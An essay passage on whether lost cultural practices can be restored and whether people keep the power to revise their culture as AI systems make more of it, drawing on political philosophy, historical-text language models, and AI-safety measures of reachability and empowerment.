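If the islanders built a boat that no expert could tell apart from the one in the museum, it might still be worth less, by an argument that Elliot (1982) makes about landscapes in *Faking Nature*. In his example, a mining company wants to dig up coastal dunes and promises to restore them exactly. Elliot calls the claim that this would make up for the loss "the restoration thesis", and he rejects it even for a perfect restoration.

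Elliot's argument relies on examples from art. In one, someone promises you a Vermeer for your birthday but gives you an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You would be disappointed even though the two look the same, because part of what you wanted was a painting that a particular man made at a particular stage of his life. A thief who secretly swapped a real Vermeer for the replica would have taken something from you even if you never found out. Origins can also lower a thing's value. Elliot imagines treasuring a delicate carving until he learns that its maker killed someone for the bone.

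In the same way, he argues, people value a wild forest partly for its continuity with the past, which felling and replanting would interrupt. He grants that other considerations may outweigh this loss and that a restored forest is worth incomparably more than a plastic one. He also thinks environmentalists usually do better to point out that companies' restorations don't work.

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light (1998) rejects the comparison with forgery and distinguishes malicious from benevolent restoration. Elliot's mining company is malicious because it offers the copy in advance as an excuse for destroying the original. People who replant a forest that someone else felled long ago aren't excusing its destruction, and the islanders and the Hebrew revivalists resemble them. A government would be arguing like the mining company if it let AI systems displace its storytellers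 on the grounds that the library had kept all the books.

Elliot's argument also applies only partly to culture. He values wild places because people didn't make them, but people made all of culture. His point about continuity applies better, though culture survives by copying. A grandmother who tells a story she heard from her own grandmother isn't passing off a fake. The argument is strongest for single objects, but even then a replica can look more like the original did when it was made than the original does now. According to UnHerd, workers in 1938 scoured the British Museum's Parthenon marbles with metal tools and acid, removing the patina and traces of ancient paint, so machine-carved replicas could now be more intact than the originals. A visitor might learn more from the replicas about how the sculptures once looked, but they would be no use to someone who wants to see the stones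 that Athenians carved.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People sometimes value a thing as the particular thing it is, and sometimes because of its special relation to them. In either case, a better substitute doesn't give them what they cared about. The bias isn't absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), but it would give the storytelling country some reason to keep its human storytellers even if the AI stories really were better.

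Two replies try to explain this reason in other terms. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that many of Cohen's cases need no special bias, because historical significance can itself be a source of value. An old practice may then be worth more than its replacement once we count its history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, finds the reason in people's attachments, which are painful to sever, and extends it to things of fairly neutral value. If a tradition's last adherent has died, its history could still give outsiders a reason to care on Sass's account, but on Quigley's there would be no attachment left to protect.

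Cohen's argument is a better reason to keep a practice than to bring back a lost one. By the thirtieth year, children in the storytelling country love the AI stories about their own dogs. Those stories now exist and have value, so a consistent conservative who arrived that year would have some reason to defend them against people who want to restore the old stories.

### Strict and loose restoration

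This makes it difficult to define an irreversible cultural change as one after which nobody can restore the earlier state. If restoration must include the original objects and an unbroken chain of transmission, nobody can restore anything that has lapsed, and the end of a fashion in hats is as irreversible as the end of counting coups. If a recognisable likeness is enough, people can often restore the earlier state, perhaps more easily now that developers can train language models on historical texts, but we can learn little from their success about who has power over the culture.

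The company that runs the country's storytelling systems could notice a wave of nostalgia and switch them to the old plots and dialects. Within a month, most of the stories people hear would closely resemble those of thirty years ago. The country would have its stories back in a loose sense, but its citizens would have no more influence over them than before, and the company could switch the systems again the next year. The Hebrew revivalists ended up further from their original, since they wanted the language of the Bible and got something else. But they ran the schools and coined many of the words themselves, and they could at least argue with one another about results they disliked.

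The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because we can ask whether a particular practice can be resumed and serve its original purpose, without demanding a perfect restoration or settling for a vague resemblance. Children can grow up speaking Hebrew at home again, but a Crow warrior can no longer win honour by planting a coup stick before an enemy. That loss is irreversible in a stronger sense than the one in which every change is. This test separates serious losses from trivial ones fairly well, though people will still disagree about borderline cases such as the Sun Dance.

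The second half is harder to avoid. Even a carefully specified likeness only compares two states of a culture. It leaves out who caused the change and who could change things again. The Crow lost counting coups together with much of their independence, but they could have lost the first without the second. If they had stayed fully independent and made a lasting peace with all their neighbours, counting coups would have stopped making sense just as completely, and the Crow would have ended it themselves.

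## Keeping the capacity to choose and revise a culture

The Crow's revision capacity, meaning their ability to change their way of life again, is hard to observe directly. If a village has baked the same bread for a century, the villagers may like it or may be unable to change it. An outsider couldn't tell which until someone wanted different bread.

To choose and revise their culture, people need to know of alternatives, be able to judge them, have the skill to make culture, and be able to act together. Their actions must also affect the culture. It helps to ask what would show that each of these was missing.

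### Signs that a part is missing

People can't choose what they have never heard of and can't imagine. A researcher could test whether young parents in the storytelling country know of an alternative by asking them how a child might get a bedtime story without an AI system. If hardly anyone could describe another way, the knowledge would be gone, even if the library still had all the old books. Parents who don't remember the old practice might still have seen human storytelling in a neighbouring country, or might think of something nobody has tried. Foreign cultures are therefore a useful source of alternatives, but the country would lose that source if its neighbours all adopted the same storytelling systems.

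People who know of an alternative must also be able to judge it for reasons related to the alternative itself. Suppose the AI storytellers praised human storytelling in March and mocked it in April, and public opinion followed them both times, although hardly anyone had heard a human storyteller in between. People's opinions of human stories would then depend on what the AI systems said about them. If families instead tried human stories for a month, and some changed their minds because of what they heard, their judgement would be at least partly intact. This test doesn't settle the harder problem of whether people can judge a change that has formed their own tastes.

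People lack the skill to make culture if they can't produce something that differs, in a way they intended, from what they would otherwise get. A father who wants a sadder ending and can write one has this skill. A father who gets that ending from an AI system by explaining what is wrong with the cheerful one largely has it too. A father who can only reject endings until a tolerable one appears has much less of it. People can also relearn skills, perhaps from the country's few hundred writers, so the test should allow time to practise.

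Much of culture also depends on other people sharing it, since a child can't do much with a story that no one else on the playground knows. If most people want a change provided that others join in, and it still never happens, they lack the ability to act together. For example, seventy of a hundred parents at a kindergarten might say in a secret ballot that they would tell stories themselves if most of the others did. Without a ballot or a meeting, they might never find this out, and all seventy might go on using the AI system. Revenge cycles persist for a similar reason, so people often lacked this ability long before AI.

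Even skilled and well-organised people may find that nothing they do affects their culture. Testing for this would require comparing what happens after they act with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the parents of one province stop using AI stories for a year. Their choice has changed the culture if their children start retelling the parents' stories and other provinces pick some of them up, but not if the children learn the usual AI plots from their cousins and nobody retells the parents' stories. The change needn't be exactly what people wanted. The Hebrew revivalists changed the language children spoke, even though the result wasn't the biblical Hebrew they had wanted.

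These parts depend on one another. Citizens who couldn't judge alternatives would have little reason to use their other abilities. But people who know what they are missing and can organise themselves can usually find a teacher. Pols and Romijn point out that a party can lose options through an external change, such as the loss of land, or an internal one, such as reduced capacities. In the storytelling country, most of the loss would be internal, so even a sophisticated count of options could leave it out.

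Pols and Romijn also cite the philosopher Bryan Norton, who argues that a community's cultural and social institutions maintain and update its knowledge of how to live within the limits of its land. On this view, damaging those institutions endangers even people who don't value the culture for its own sake, because they may need that knowledge when circumstances change.

### A culture's character and its structure

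Political philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what a liberal state should protect if it wants to protect a minority culture. Will Kymlicka gave an influential answer in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), and Bogoros (1994) reconstructs his argument in *Culture and the Abstract Individual*. People need freedom partly because they may be wrong about what makes a life good, so they must be able to examine and change their beliefs. But they also need a range of options to choose from, which no individual chooses and which culture provides, largely through stories. Bogoros gives the example of fairy tales. Children learn from them about the good king, the evil wizard and the faithful princess, and learn which of these characters people admire, so even a child who would rather be the wizard got the idea from the tale.

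Kymlicka calls this background of meaningful options a "context of choice", and argues that liberals who value freedom have to value it too. He distinguishes a culture's character from its structure. The character is the culture's norms, values and practices, such as a rain dance, at a particular time. The structure is the community itself, as a context of choice for its members. The community can survive when its members give up a practice, and Kymlicka thinks a liberal state should protect only the structure.

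Kymlicka's example is the Quiet Revolution in Quebec. In the 1960s, French-speaking Quebecers rapidly turned a society in which the Catholic Church had great authority into a much more secular one, and the provincial government took over the Church's role as leader of the community. Much of the culture's earlier character disappeared. But the French-speaking community, in his view, continued to exist, and its members could choose among more ways of life than their parents could. Probably nobody could restore the earlier Quebec, but the Quiet Revolution seems to have increased Quebecers' capacity to revise their culture.

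French speakers elsewhere in Canada had less reason to see it as one. They had belonged to a French-Canadian community that extended beyond Quebec, but once the provincial government led it, living in Quebec became almost a condition of membership. Those outside tried to reassert separate identities, such as Franco-Ontarian or Franco-Manitoban, and relied heavily on federal support. By revising their own culture, Quebecers had also changed the culture of people who had no vote in the province.

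Bogoros argues that the distinction between a culture's character and its structure doesn't hold. Kymlicka maintains that people can't move from one culture to another without seriously harming their ability to make meaningful choices. But if only structure mattered, Bogoros argues, any functioning community should be able to support that ability. She concludes that people's choices also get their meaning from the character of their own culture.

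Kymlicka could reply that people who move mainly miss a familiar language and history, and that both can outlast almost any particular norm. This seems partly right, although a language and a history are also contents of a culture. The distinction between a culture and its contents is perhaps best understood as a matter of degree. A language, for example, can survive losing any one word, but not losing all its words in a week.

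Some parts of a culture also matter more than others to people's ability to revise it. If a society gave up the custom of letting young people argue with their elders, its members would find it harder to revise their other norms. The same would be true if they stopped holding public meetings or teaching every child to write. Anyone who wants to protect the ability to revise a culture therefore can't be wholly neutral about what that culture contains.

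The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) relied on a similar idea when he asked how far the public should support art and the humanities. He proposed that the state should attend to the structure of the culture rather than promote particular contents. A rich structure offers many distinct opportunities to find value, and he thought the people who inherit it should regard themselves as trustees for those who will live in it later. He also argued that taxpayers who don't enjoy high culture still benefit from it, because popular culture draws on it. That argument won't persuade someone who sees no connection between high culture and the things she likes, but the idea of trusteeship doesn't depend on that argument.

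However, a culture can be rich even if its members can't revise it. The storytelling country's AI systems might offer stories in every dialect and in hundreds of styles that no human author ever tried. If each style counts as a distinct opportunity, the country's culture is richer than before. But its citizens may still be unable to change what the systems produce, or to make anything comparable themselves. Dworkin's criterion is better suited to assessing the range of options in a culture than people's capacity to revise it.

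### Rawls, and communities that don't prize revision

The philosopher John Rawls based his theory of justice on a view of citizens as having two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is valuable in human life. Kymlicka (2011), in *The Essentialist Critique of Multiculturalism*, argues that protecting people's cultural context of choice can help them exercise both powers.

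Rawls illustrates revision with Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. Saul's deepest aims changed, and we might say he was no longer the same person. But Rawls thinks that, for purposes of political justice, a convert remains the same citizen, with the same basic rights and property. This wasn't so in many historical societies, where a person's rights depended on religion.

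Bogoros quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan on why even someone confident in her beliefs should want to be able to revise them. Buchanan compares forming a conception of the good to constructing a theory. Theories are sometimes wrong, so a person should regard her conception as revisable in principle, however sure of it she is. The argument applies to cultures too, since most people today would reject much of what their ancestors believed about women's proper place.

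Rawls's power to revise belongs to individuals, but people can't revise a culture one at a time. Even if every parent in the storytelling country were free to change her mind about AI stories and switch off the system at home, the playground would stay as it was if the parents couldn't coordinate. The people of a country could therefore have everything Rawls asks for and still be unable to change its culture.

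Some communities don't want their members to revise their beliefs much. Bogoros discusses the Hutterites, a Christian group who live communally, restrict their contact with the rest of society and defer to religious authority. They value unquestioning acceptance of their beliefs. Members' choices may mean a great deal to them, but what gives those choices meaning also discourages members from reconsidering them. Bogoros finds a milder version of this problem in the choice to become a housewife. A woman may make that choice freely and, in doing so, give up the education and outside contacts she would need to choose differently later. Bogoros concludes that Kymlicka's way of protecting cultures may undermine the ability to revise one's beliefs and choices, which liberals care about.

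The Hutterites might object that revising one's culture is a liberal ideal they don't share, so losing the ability to do it would be no catastrophe for them. Part of the answer is that people can have an ability without admiring or using it. Rawls accepts that many people can't imagine themselves without their religious convictions, and he doesn't ask them to keep a critical distance from their faith. His claim about revision concerns only their status as citizens.

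More practically, keeping a culture the same requires most of the abilities needed to change it. Suppose a Hutterite colony wanted to keep AI companions away from its children. The adults would have to understand what the companions offer, decide they don't want it, agree on a rule, provide songs and company of their own, and find that the rule made a difference. A colony that couldn't do these things might lose its way of life without deciding to give it up. The Hutterites therefore have reason to value most parts of revision capacity, even if they hope never to revise anything.

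Neither answer removes the conflict over children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents were using their capacity to preserve a culture, but their children would learn less about other ways to live. The definition of revision capacity doesn't specify how much a fifteen-year-old should know about the alternatives, so someone has to decide.

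### Can a state guarantee that a culture survives?

Charles Taylor, the philosopher who reviewed Lear's book on the Crow, defended the pursuit of cultural survival in a 1992 essay about Quebec. Quebec had passed laws to protect French. Francophones and immigrants couldn't send their children to English-language schools, although Canadian anglophones could. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs had to be in French only. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign rule but accepted that Quebec could require French alongside another language. Quebec then re-enacted the rule under a constitutional clause that lets legislatures override some judgments for a limited period.

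Taylor thinks much of the purpose of Quebec's language laws is to make sure that people in the future will want to speak French. In his words, policies of this kind "actively seek to create members of the community". A liberal might try to justify the laws by treating French as a shared resource, like clean air, that the state keeps available for anyone who wants it, but this would leave out the goal of creating future speakers. Taylor believes a society can pursue that goal and still be liberal, provided that it respects people who don't share the goal and protects fundamental liberties such as free speech and due process. He considers the freedom to choose the language of a shop sign less fundamental, and thinks a government may restrict it for a strong enough reason.

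The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that nobody can preserve a culture the way conservationists preserve a species. A tradition continues because people who grow up in it find it convincing and take it up. The state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would deprive those people of the "freedom to say yes or no". He adds that even a majority culture under no threat survives only if its members keep revising it, sometimes to the point of breaking with their own traditions. The urban culture of the nineteenth century, for example, preserved some of its features only by transforming itself. He thinks even the traditions of fairly closed groups such as the Amish can last only if later generations have the option of leaving.

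Habermas accepts that equal rights can lead to state subsidies and self-administration for minorities, and that indigenous peoples can appeal to special moral reasons arising from their history. He thinks everyone should be able to grow up in a cultural heritage without discrimination, and then continue it, transform it or turn away from it.

He seems clearly right about the most ambitious version of the goal, which he quotes from Taylor, of maintaining a culture's distinctness "not just now but forever". No government could ensure this without deciding for people who haven't been born. But whether someone can say yes to a tradition often depends on what other people have already chosen. In a town of a hundred French-speaking families, each might hope that its grandchildren will be able to live and work in French, but also see an advantage in sending its own child to an English school. If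 they all choose the English school, the grandchildren may be free to take evening classes in French, but they won't find a French-speaking employer.

A law that requires French schools would take an option away from these parents but keep a larger one open for their grandchildren, who could still repeal the law. It would let the families act together, much like the kindergarten parents' ballot. It would damage people's capacity to revise their culture if it also prevented children from learning about other ways of life, or if later citizens couldn't change it. The argument is less comforting for an immigrant family that never shared the hope and can't outvote those who do.

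Kymlicka (2016) takes a position between the two. He holds that a state can protect a context of choice while staying neutral about the good life, and that justice may require this protection where it remedies disadvantages that people didn't choose. The political theorist Anne Phillips, whom he quotes in his 2011 paper, objects that multiculturalism can become a "cultural straitjacket" that presses members of a minority to be authentic and denies them the chance to borrow from other cultures and redefine themselves. If so, trying to protect people's context of choice would reduce their revision capacity.

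Kymlicka answers that critics of this kind confuse academic theories with government policies, and both with everyday talk about ethnic groups. He adds that in many cases, including Quebec's, national minorities with their own governments have adopted more liberal policies than the larger society around them. This evidence is limited. Kymlicka acknowledges that researchers have systematically studied very few multicultural policies. Minorities that win autonomy may also have been unusually well organised to begin with. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that protecting a minority's institutions generally freezes its culture.

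### Nobody chose the culture in the first place

One could object that people never had the power to choose or revise their culture. Nobody chose English grammar or the idea of romantic love, and Kymlicka himself says that individuals don't choose the range of options their culture gives them. If culture has always developed without anyone in charge, people may have little such power for AI to take away.

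*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which states the argument more fully, provides the basis for a reply. People influence culture explicitly when they teach, criticise, moderate content or deliberately promote certain values. They also influence it implicitly, because culture depends on human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a culture without it.

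The two versions of a bedtime story that compete in a village show how strong such influence can be. Suppose that both start with the same number of tellers. In every round of retelling, each teller of the version that families prefer passes it on to three people for every two who learn the other version from one of its tellers. The ratio between the versions then grows by half each round:

*ratio after n rounds = 1.5ⁿ*

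After five rounds, about 88% of tellers know the preferred version, and after ten rounds more than 98% do. If families preferred the other version by the same margin, it would win instead, so the outcome depends on what they like. If AI systems told the stories and chose the versions that other AI systems had told most often, the families could have the same preferences without affecting which version won.

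This shows that people have something to lose even if they never planned their culture, but not that they were fully able to revise it. A parent who picks one version of a story for tonight hasn't compared two futures for the village, and might have wanted to keep both versions if anyone had asked. Implicit influence means that the culture responds to people's preferences, but people can have it and still be completely unable to act together. Historical societies may have had a good deal of implicit influence and very little ability to act together, which would explain why they could drop an unpopular song but not a blood feud.

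People have also deliberately revised large parts of their culture without choosing all of it. Habermas discusses feminism as an example. The prevailing definitions gave women no adequate way even to express their needs, so their political struggle was at first about how to interpret women's interests and achievements. Where it succeeded, men also had to change how they understood themselves.

Feminists didn't get what they wanted in one step either. Liberal reforms gave women formal equality in the competition for jobs and education, which made the inequality in their actual lives more obvious. Governments then introduced special rules about pregnancy, motherhood and divorce. Some of these made women riskier to employ or reinforced old stereotypes, and feminists criticised them too. Habermas concludes that women's rights can't even be properly formulated until those affected explain in public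 what counts as equal treatment in typical cases. Revising a culture seems to consist largely of this kind of repeated correction, which doesn't require anyone to have a plan for the whole.

### Whose capacity it is

Like irreversibility, the capacity to revise a culture can differ from one group to another. Suppose two thousand people in the storytelling country, at the company and in a ministry, understand how the systems work, can compare different kinds of stories, and can change what children hear by the next evening, while everyone else only listens. Human beings could still revise the country's culture, but most of its citizens couldn't.

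Arguments about gradual disempowerment usually concern the influence of humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues write that debate often focuses on a small group of people gaining power through AI, and that we must also consider people handing a great deal of power to AI systems. A mother who dislikes the stories may find these possibilities hard to tell apart. If the company's staff hold the power, she might one day persuade them, or her daughter might get a job there. But neither prospect gives her much influence now, so it would be misleading to report only that humanity had kept its capacity to revise its culture.

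Requiring everyone to take part in making culture would be too strict. Taylor says Jean-Jacques Rousseau contrasted the modern theatre, where professionals perform in a closed hall for a paying audience, with the open-air festivals of a true republic, where the people are both spectators and show. Rousseau thought a free society had to do without differentiated roles and needed a very tight common purpose. Taylor calls this combination the formula for the most terrible forms of homogenising tyranny, starting with the Jacobins. One novelist can write for a hundred thousand readers who don't want to write, as long as they can find other novelists when they dislike her books and some of their children could become novelists.

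A minority can therefore hold most of the skill without much harm to everyone else. Letting a minority hold all the judgement is more dangerous, because readers who can't tell a good book from a bad one have no check on the people who write for them. Readers also need some way to act on their judgement. In the storytelling country, most parents might become dissatisfied while nobody at the company agrees with them. The parents still have the capacity to choose if they could then change the stories children hear by setting up a rival, passing a law or going back to telling stories themselves. They don't have it if they would need the company's permission, even if the company has always given it so far.

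## Cases where one survives without the other

The storytelling country could keep both the means of restoration and its revision capacity, lose both, or keep only one. If parents need the company's permission to change their children's stories, they may still get the old stories back, because the company may agree. People who need nobody's permission may be unable to recover the old stories if no one remembers them.

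### Four futures for the storytelling country

Suppose AI systems tell about half of a country's stories, grandparents tell most of the rest, and schools set aside an hour a week for children to invent their own. If people turned against the AI stories, they could return to the old practice within a year or so or try something new, so the country has kept both options. The Jews who revived Hebrew were in a similar position, at least if restoring a culture means resuming a practice rather than recovering its exact earlier form.

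In one imagined future, a fire has destroyed the library's recordings of the old stories, the old dialect has died out, and hardly anyone remembers the plots. But children who grew up on AI stories began acting out their own on the playground. As adults, they wrote these down, argued about them, and switched off the AI systems they disliked. Nobody can restore the old storytelling, but people can change the new kind if enough of them want to. Quebec after the Quiet Revolution is similar because its Catholic past probably can't be restored yet its people have kept revising their culture.

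In the switch future, a company's systems hold all the old plots and dialects. Once a year, citizens vote on whether children should hear the old stories or the current ones, and the company complies within a month. Citizens have no other way to affect what children hear. The old stories remain available on demand, but the citizens have very little revision capacity left. No real society fits this description yet, although developers have already built something like the company's archive.

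Finally, in the silent future, the old stories have disappeared and the company tells whatever it likes. The nearest real cases are small. When a New Guinea clan lost a war and its survivors joined the winners, nobody was left who could restore the clan's customs or revise them as a clan. Even those survivors could presumably still argue about the customs of their new community. Whole societies in this condition are hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this is because even the worst regimes and ideologies of the past relied on people, which left people some influence over them.

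### Language models that learn only from old texts

The closest thing to the company's archive is a language model trained only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish from before 1918, explains the appeal. A modern model that imitates an earlier period has also learned what happened afterwards, whereas a model trained only on old texts has the vocabulary, facts and gaps of its sources.

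*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026, which they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens from between 1700 and 1913 to train TypewriterLM. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, present such models as a way of giving the past a voice.

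Models like TypewriterLM restore older language fairly well. Luo and colleagues took a standard test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, removed the scenes that needed modern knowledge, and had a modern model rewrite some of the rest in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. With the older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54% but remained higher.

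The models recover facts less reliably. When Luo and colleagues asked about historical events from before each model's cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%.

Talkie also doesn't restore the culture of any particular year, because it mixes books from several generations, and no culture was ever in that state. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply to a different question named Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor. The historian also asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home. The personas they described were overwhelmingly male, and surprisingly many lived in London.

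Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, object that the talkie model speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". People never printed much of what they said and wrote, libraries haven't digitised much of what they did print, and nobody has transcribed most of the handwritten pages that libraries have scanned. For example, nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, while 0.07% comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, a London court, which preserve some ordinary speech. A story that a grandmother told in dialect and never wrote down is among the least likely things to survive in such a model. Small languages also have less text to train on. *Wieszcz-XIX* estimates that a million words are enough to train a model with about a hundred thousand parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, whereas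 talkie has 13 billion.

Modern influence also gets into these models. Some of it is factual. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library records dated some journals by the year the series began. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and would be much harder to detect. The rest comes from training the models to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had a present-day AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie to get higher ratings. They concede that this makes its behaviour anachronistic, and report that a smaller version spoke in listicles after the training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words, though a modern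 model still wrote some of the questions.

Whoever builds such a model therefore decides much about the past it restores. According to Polay and colleagues, the talkie team thought the usual safeguards against bigoted answers would skew the model, but had already skewed it by choosing which texts to use. In the switch future, the company would make all these decisions, and citizens who voted for the old stories would get the company's version of them.

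The same technology could also add to people's revision capacity. Res Obscura proposes using these models to explore a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions and associations that people hardly noticed they had, as a way into the original sources rather than a replacement for them. A parent in the storytelling country could use one to find out how families entertained children before AI. This would work best if she could run the model herself, compare it with others and read the texts it was trained on. Luo and colleagues have released their model and data. The talkie team has released its model but not its training texts, as Polay and colleagues complain. Serious research with that model also requires a lot of computing power.

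### More expressive, but marginal

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. They write that these cultures are in some ways more vibrant and expressive than ever. Modern tools allow more elaborate traditional art, digital media spread cultural knowledge more widely, and tribes have closer ties with one another. Yet they are marginal cultures within modern states. Human culture might likewise flourish next to a much larger culture that AI systems mostly make and distribute.

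The comparison separates how much culture people make from how much influence they have, and over which culture. Indigenous artists who combine traditional and contemporary methods are revising their own culture, so in that respect their communities have kept their revision capacity. They have much less influence over the society around them, where their children watch television and look for work. The few hundred writers in the storytelling country are in a similar position, since they can write whatever they like but mostly for each other.

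"More expressive than ever" describes what people make now but leaves out most of what they have lost. The Crow may produce more art than they did in 1860, but none of them can count coup anymore. The phrase also covers many peoples, some of whom have kept far more of their language and land than others.

The comparison fits the outcome of gradual disempowerment better than the route to it. Indigenous peoples lost influence largely through conquest and government coercion, whereas in the AI scenario people give it up through many small choices that seem convenient. The larger culture in North America also consists of people, whom a minority can sue, embarrass, befriend or marry, and who may feel an obligation because of past wrongs. If AI systems made and selected most of a culture, people might have nobody to appeal to, which would leave them worse off than the comparison suggests. Kulveit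 and colleagues worry that people who can't steer their culture will have more trouble stopping it from drifting in harmful directions, though they don't consider the marginal position obviously bad in itself.

### What an agent can still reach

AI safety researchers have expressed a similar distinction mathematically while trying to build machines that don't do needless damage. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might knock over a vase because its instructions mentioned only the box. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies how to penalise such damage without listing every object in the room.

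They describe the world as a set of states and the robot, or agent, as something whose actions move the world from one state to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R(x; y)*, is in its simplest form the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from *x* to *y*. A more elaborate form gives a lower score to slower routes. One could then measure damage by asking how far the agent has put some baseline state, such as the tidy room, out of reach:

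*unreachability = 1 − R(current; baseline)*

This penalty is the mathematical version of restoration. Once the agent has broken one vase beyond repair, it can no longer return the room to its tidy state. The penalty is then at its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more vases adds nothing to it. Similarly, once a country has lost one old song for good, it can't return to its earlier culture as a whole, and a measure of this kind would not increase with any later loss.

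Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which checks every state, including those that have never occurred, and averages the losses:

*loss = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)*

One experiment compared an unreachability penalty with a relative reachability penalty in a small simulated world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Both routes make it impossible to return to the exact starting position, so the agent with the unreachability penalty had no reason to avoid the corner and took the short route. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

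The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In another simulation, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. Measuring cultural loss against the culture of 1900 would make the same mistake, counting every deliberate change since then as damage. Krakovna and colleagues do better by comparing each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment. For culture, this would require knowing how people would have changed their stories without AI, which nobody can observe.

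Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. For each goal in a chosen set, they compare how well the agent could do if it pursued that goal after taking an action with how well it could do after taking none. In their notation, *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the best score the agent can expect on goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*:

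*penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|*

If every goal is to reach one particular state, and only decreases count, this amounts to relative reachability. Turner and colleagues found that the goals needn't resemble anything the designers want, and that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect. They explain that this works because goals overlap. Breaking an expensive machine, for example, interferes with almost anything one might want to do in a factory. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the penalty's weight while the agent operates, to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

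This result is encouraging for culture, because nobody knows what later generations will want. If goals overlap as much in a society as in a simulated factory, people could protect their descendants' unknown goals by keeping a wide range of goals achievable. However, simulated worlds a few squares wide are weak evidence for such a large assumption.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are also unsuitable measures of revision capacity, because they count what the machine can still bring about rather than what people can. In the switch future, the company's systems could produce any story, so both measures would show no loss.

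### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. An introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment* (2013), defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Engineers use channel capacity to state how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the action takes the place of the message, and the later state of the world takes the place of what comes out at the other end:

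*empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A*

The mutual information *I(A; S)* is how much an observer would learn about the agent's action *A* from seeing only the later state *S*. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment ranges from zero bits, if actions change nothing, to log₂ *N* bits, if the agent can bring about any of *N* distinguishable states at will.

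The annual vote in the switch future shows what this adds to reachability. Citizens choose between two kinds of stories, so if the company always complies, their empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the company misreads the result with probability *e*, the figure becomes:

*1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)*

With one error in ten votes, citizens' empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If the company ignores the vote and tosses a coin, their empowerment is zero, but by the standard of reachability they still have a 50% chance of restoring the old stories. The zero seems more accurate, because the citizens have no influence on the outcome.

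*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the idea directly to a human who shares an environment with a robot, and treats the robot's behaviour as part of that environment. The human can adapt each action to everything that has happened so far, rather than fixing a plan in advance. That suits culture, which people tend to revise by repeated correction. The paper measures total empowerment over a whole period, so it can be compared with log₂ *N*, the number of bits needed to pick out one of *N* equally likely goals.

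### Ten possible arrangements

Suppose the storytelling country could originally have had any of ten cultural arrangements. In the old one, families tell nearly all the stories. In others, children perform them or professional storytellers travel from town to town. Assume also that people can act together and succeed at whatever they try. The four futures then differ as follows.

| Future | Arrangements people can reach | Is the old one among them? | Restoration score | Loss of relative reachability | Empowerment in bits |
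|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 9 | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | 3.17 |
| Playground | 8 | No | 0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Switch | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Silent | 1 | No | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The restoration score is 1 if people can return to the old arrangement and 0 if they can't. The mixed and switch futures get the same score, though people can choose among nine arrangements in the mixed future and only two in the switch future. Empowerment separates those two clearly, but it differs by only 0.17 bits between the mixed future and the playground future, where the old stories have disappeared. Someone who loved those stories might think such a small difference doesn't reflect the loss.

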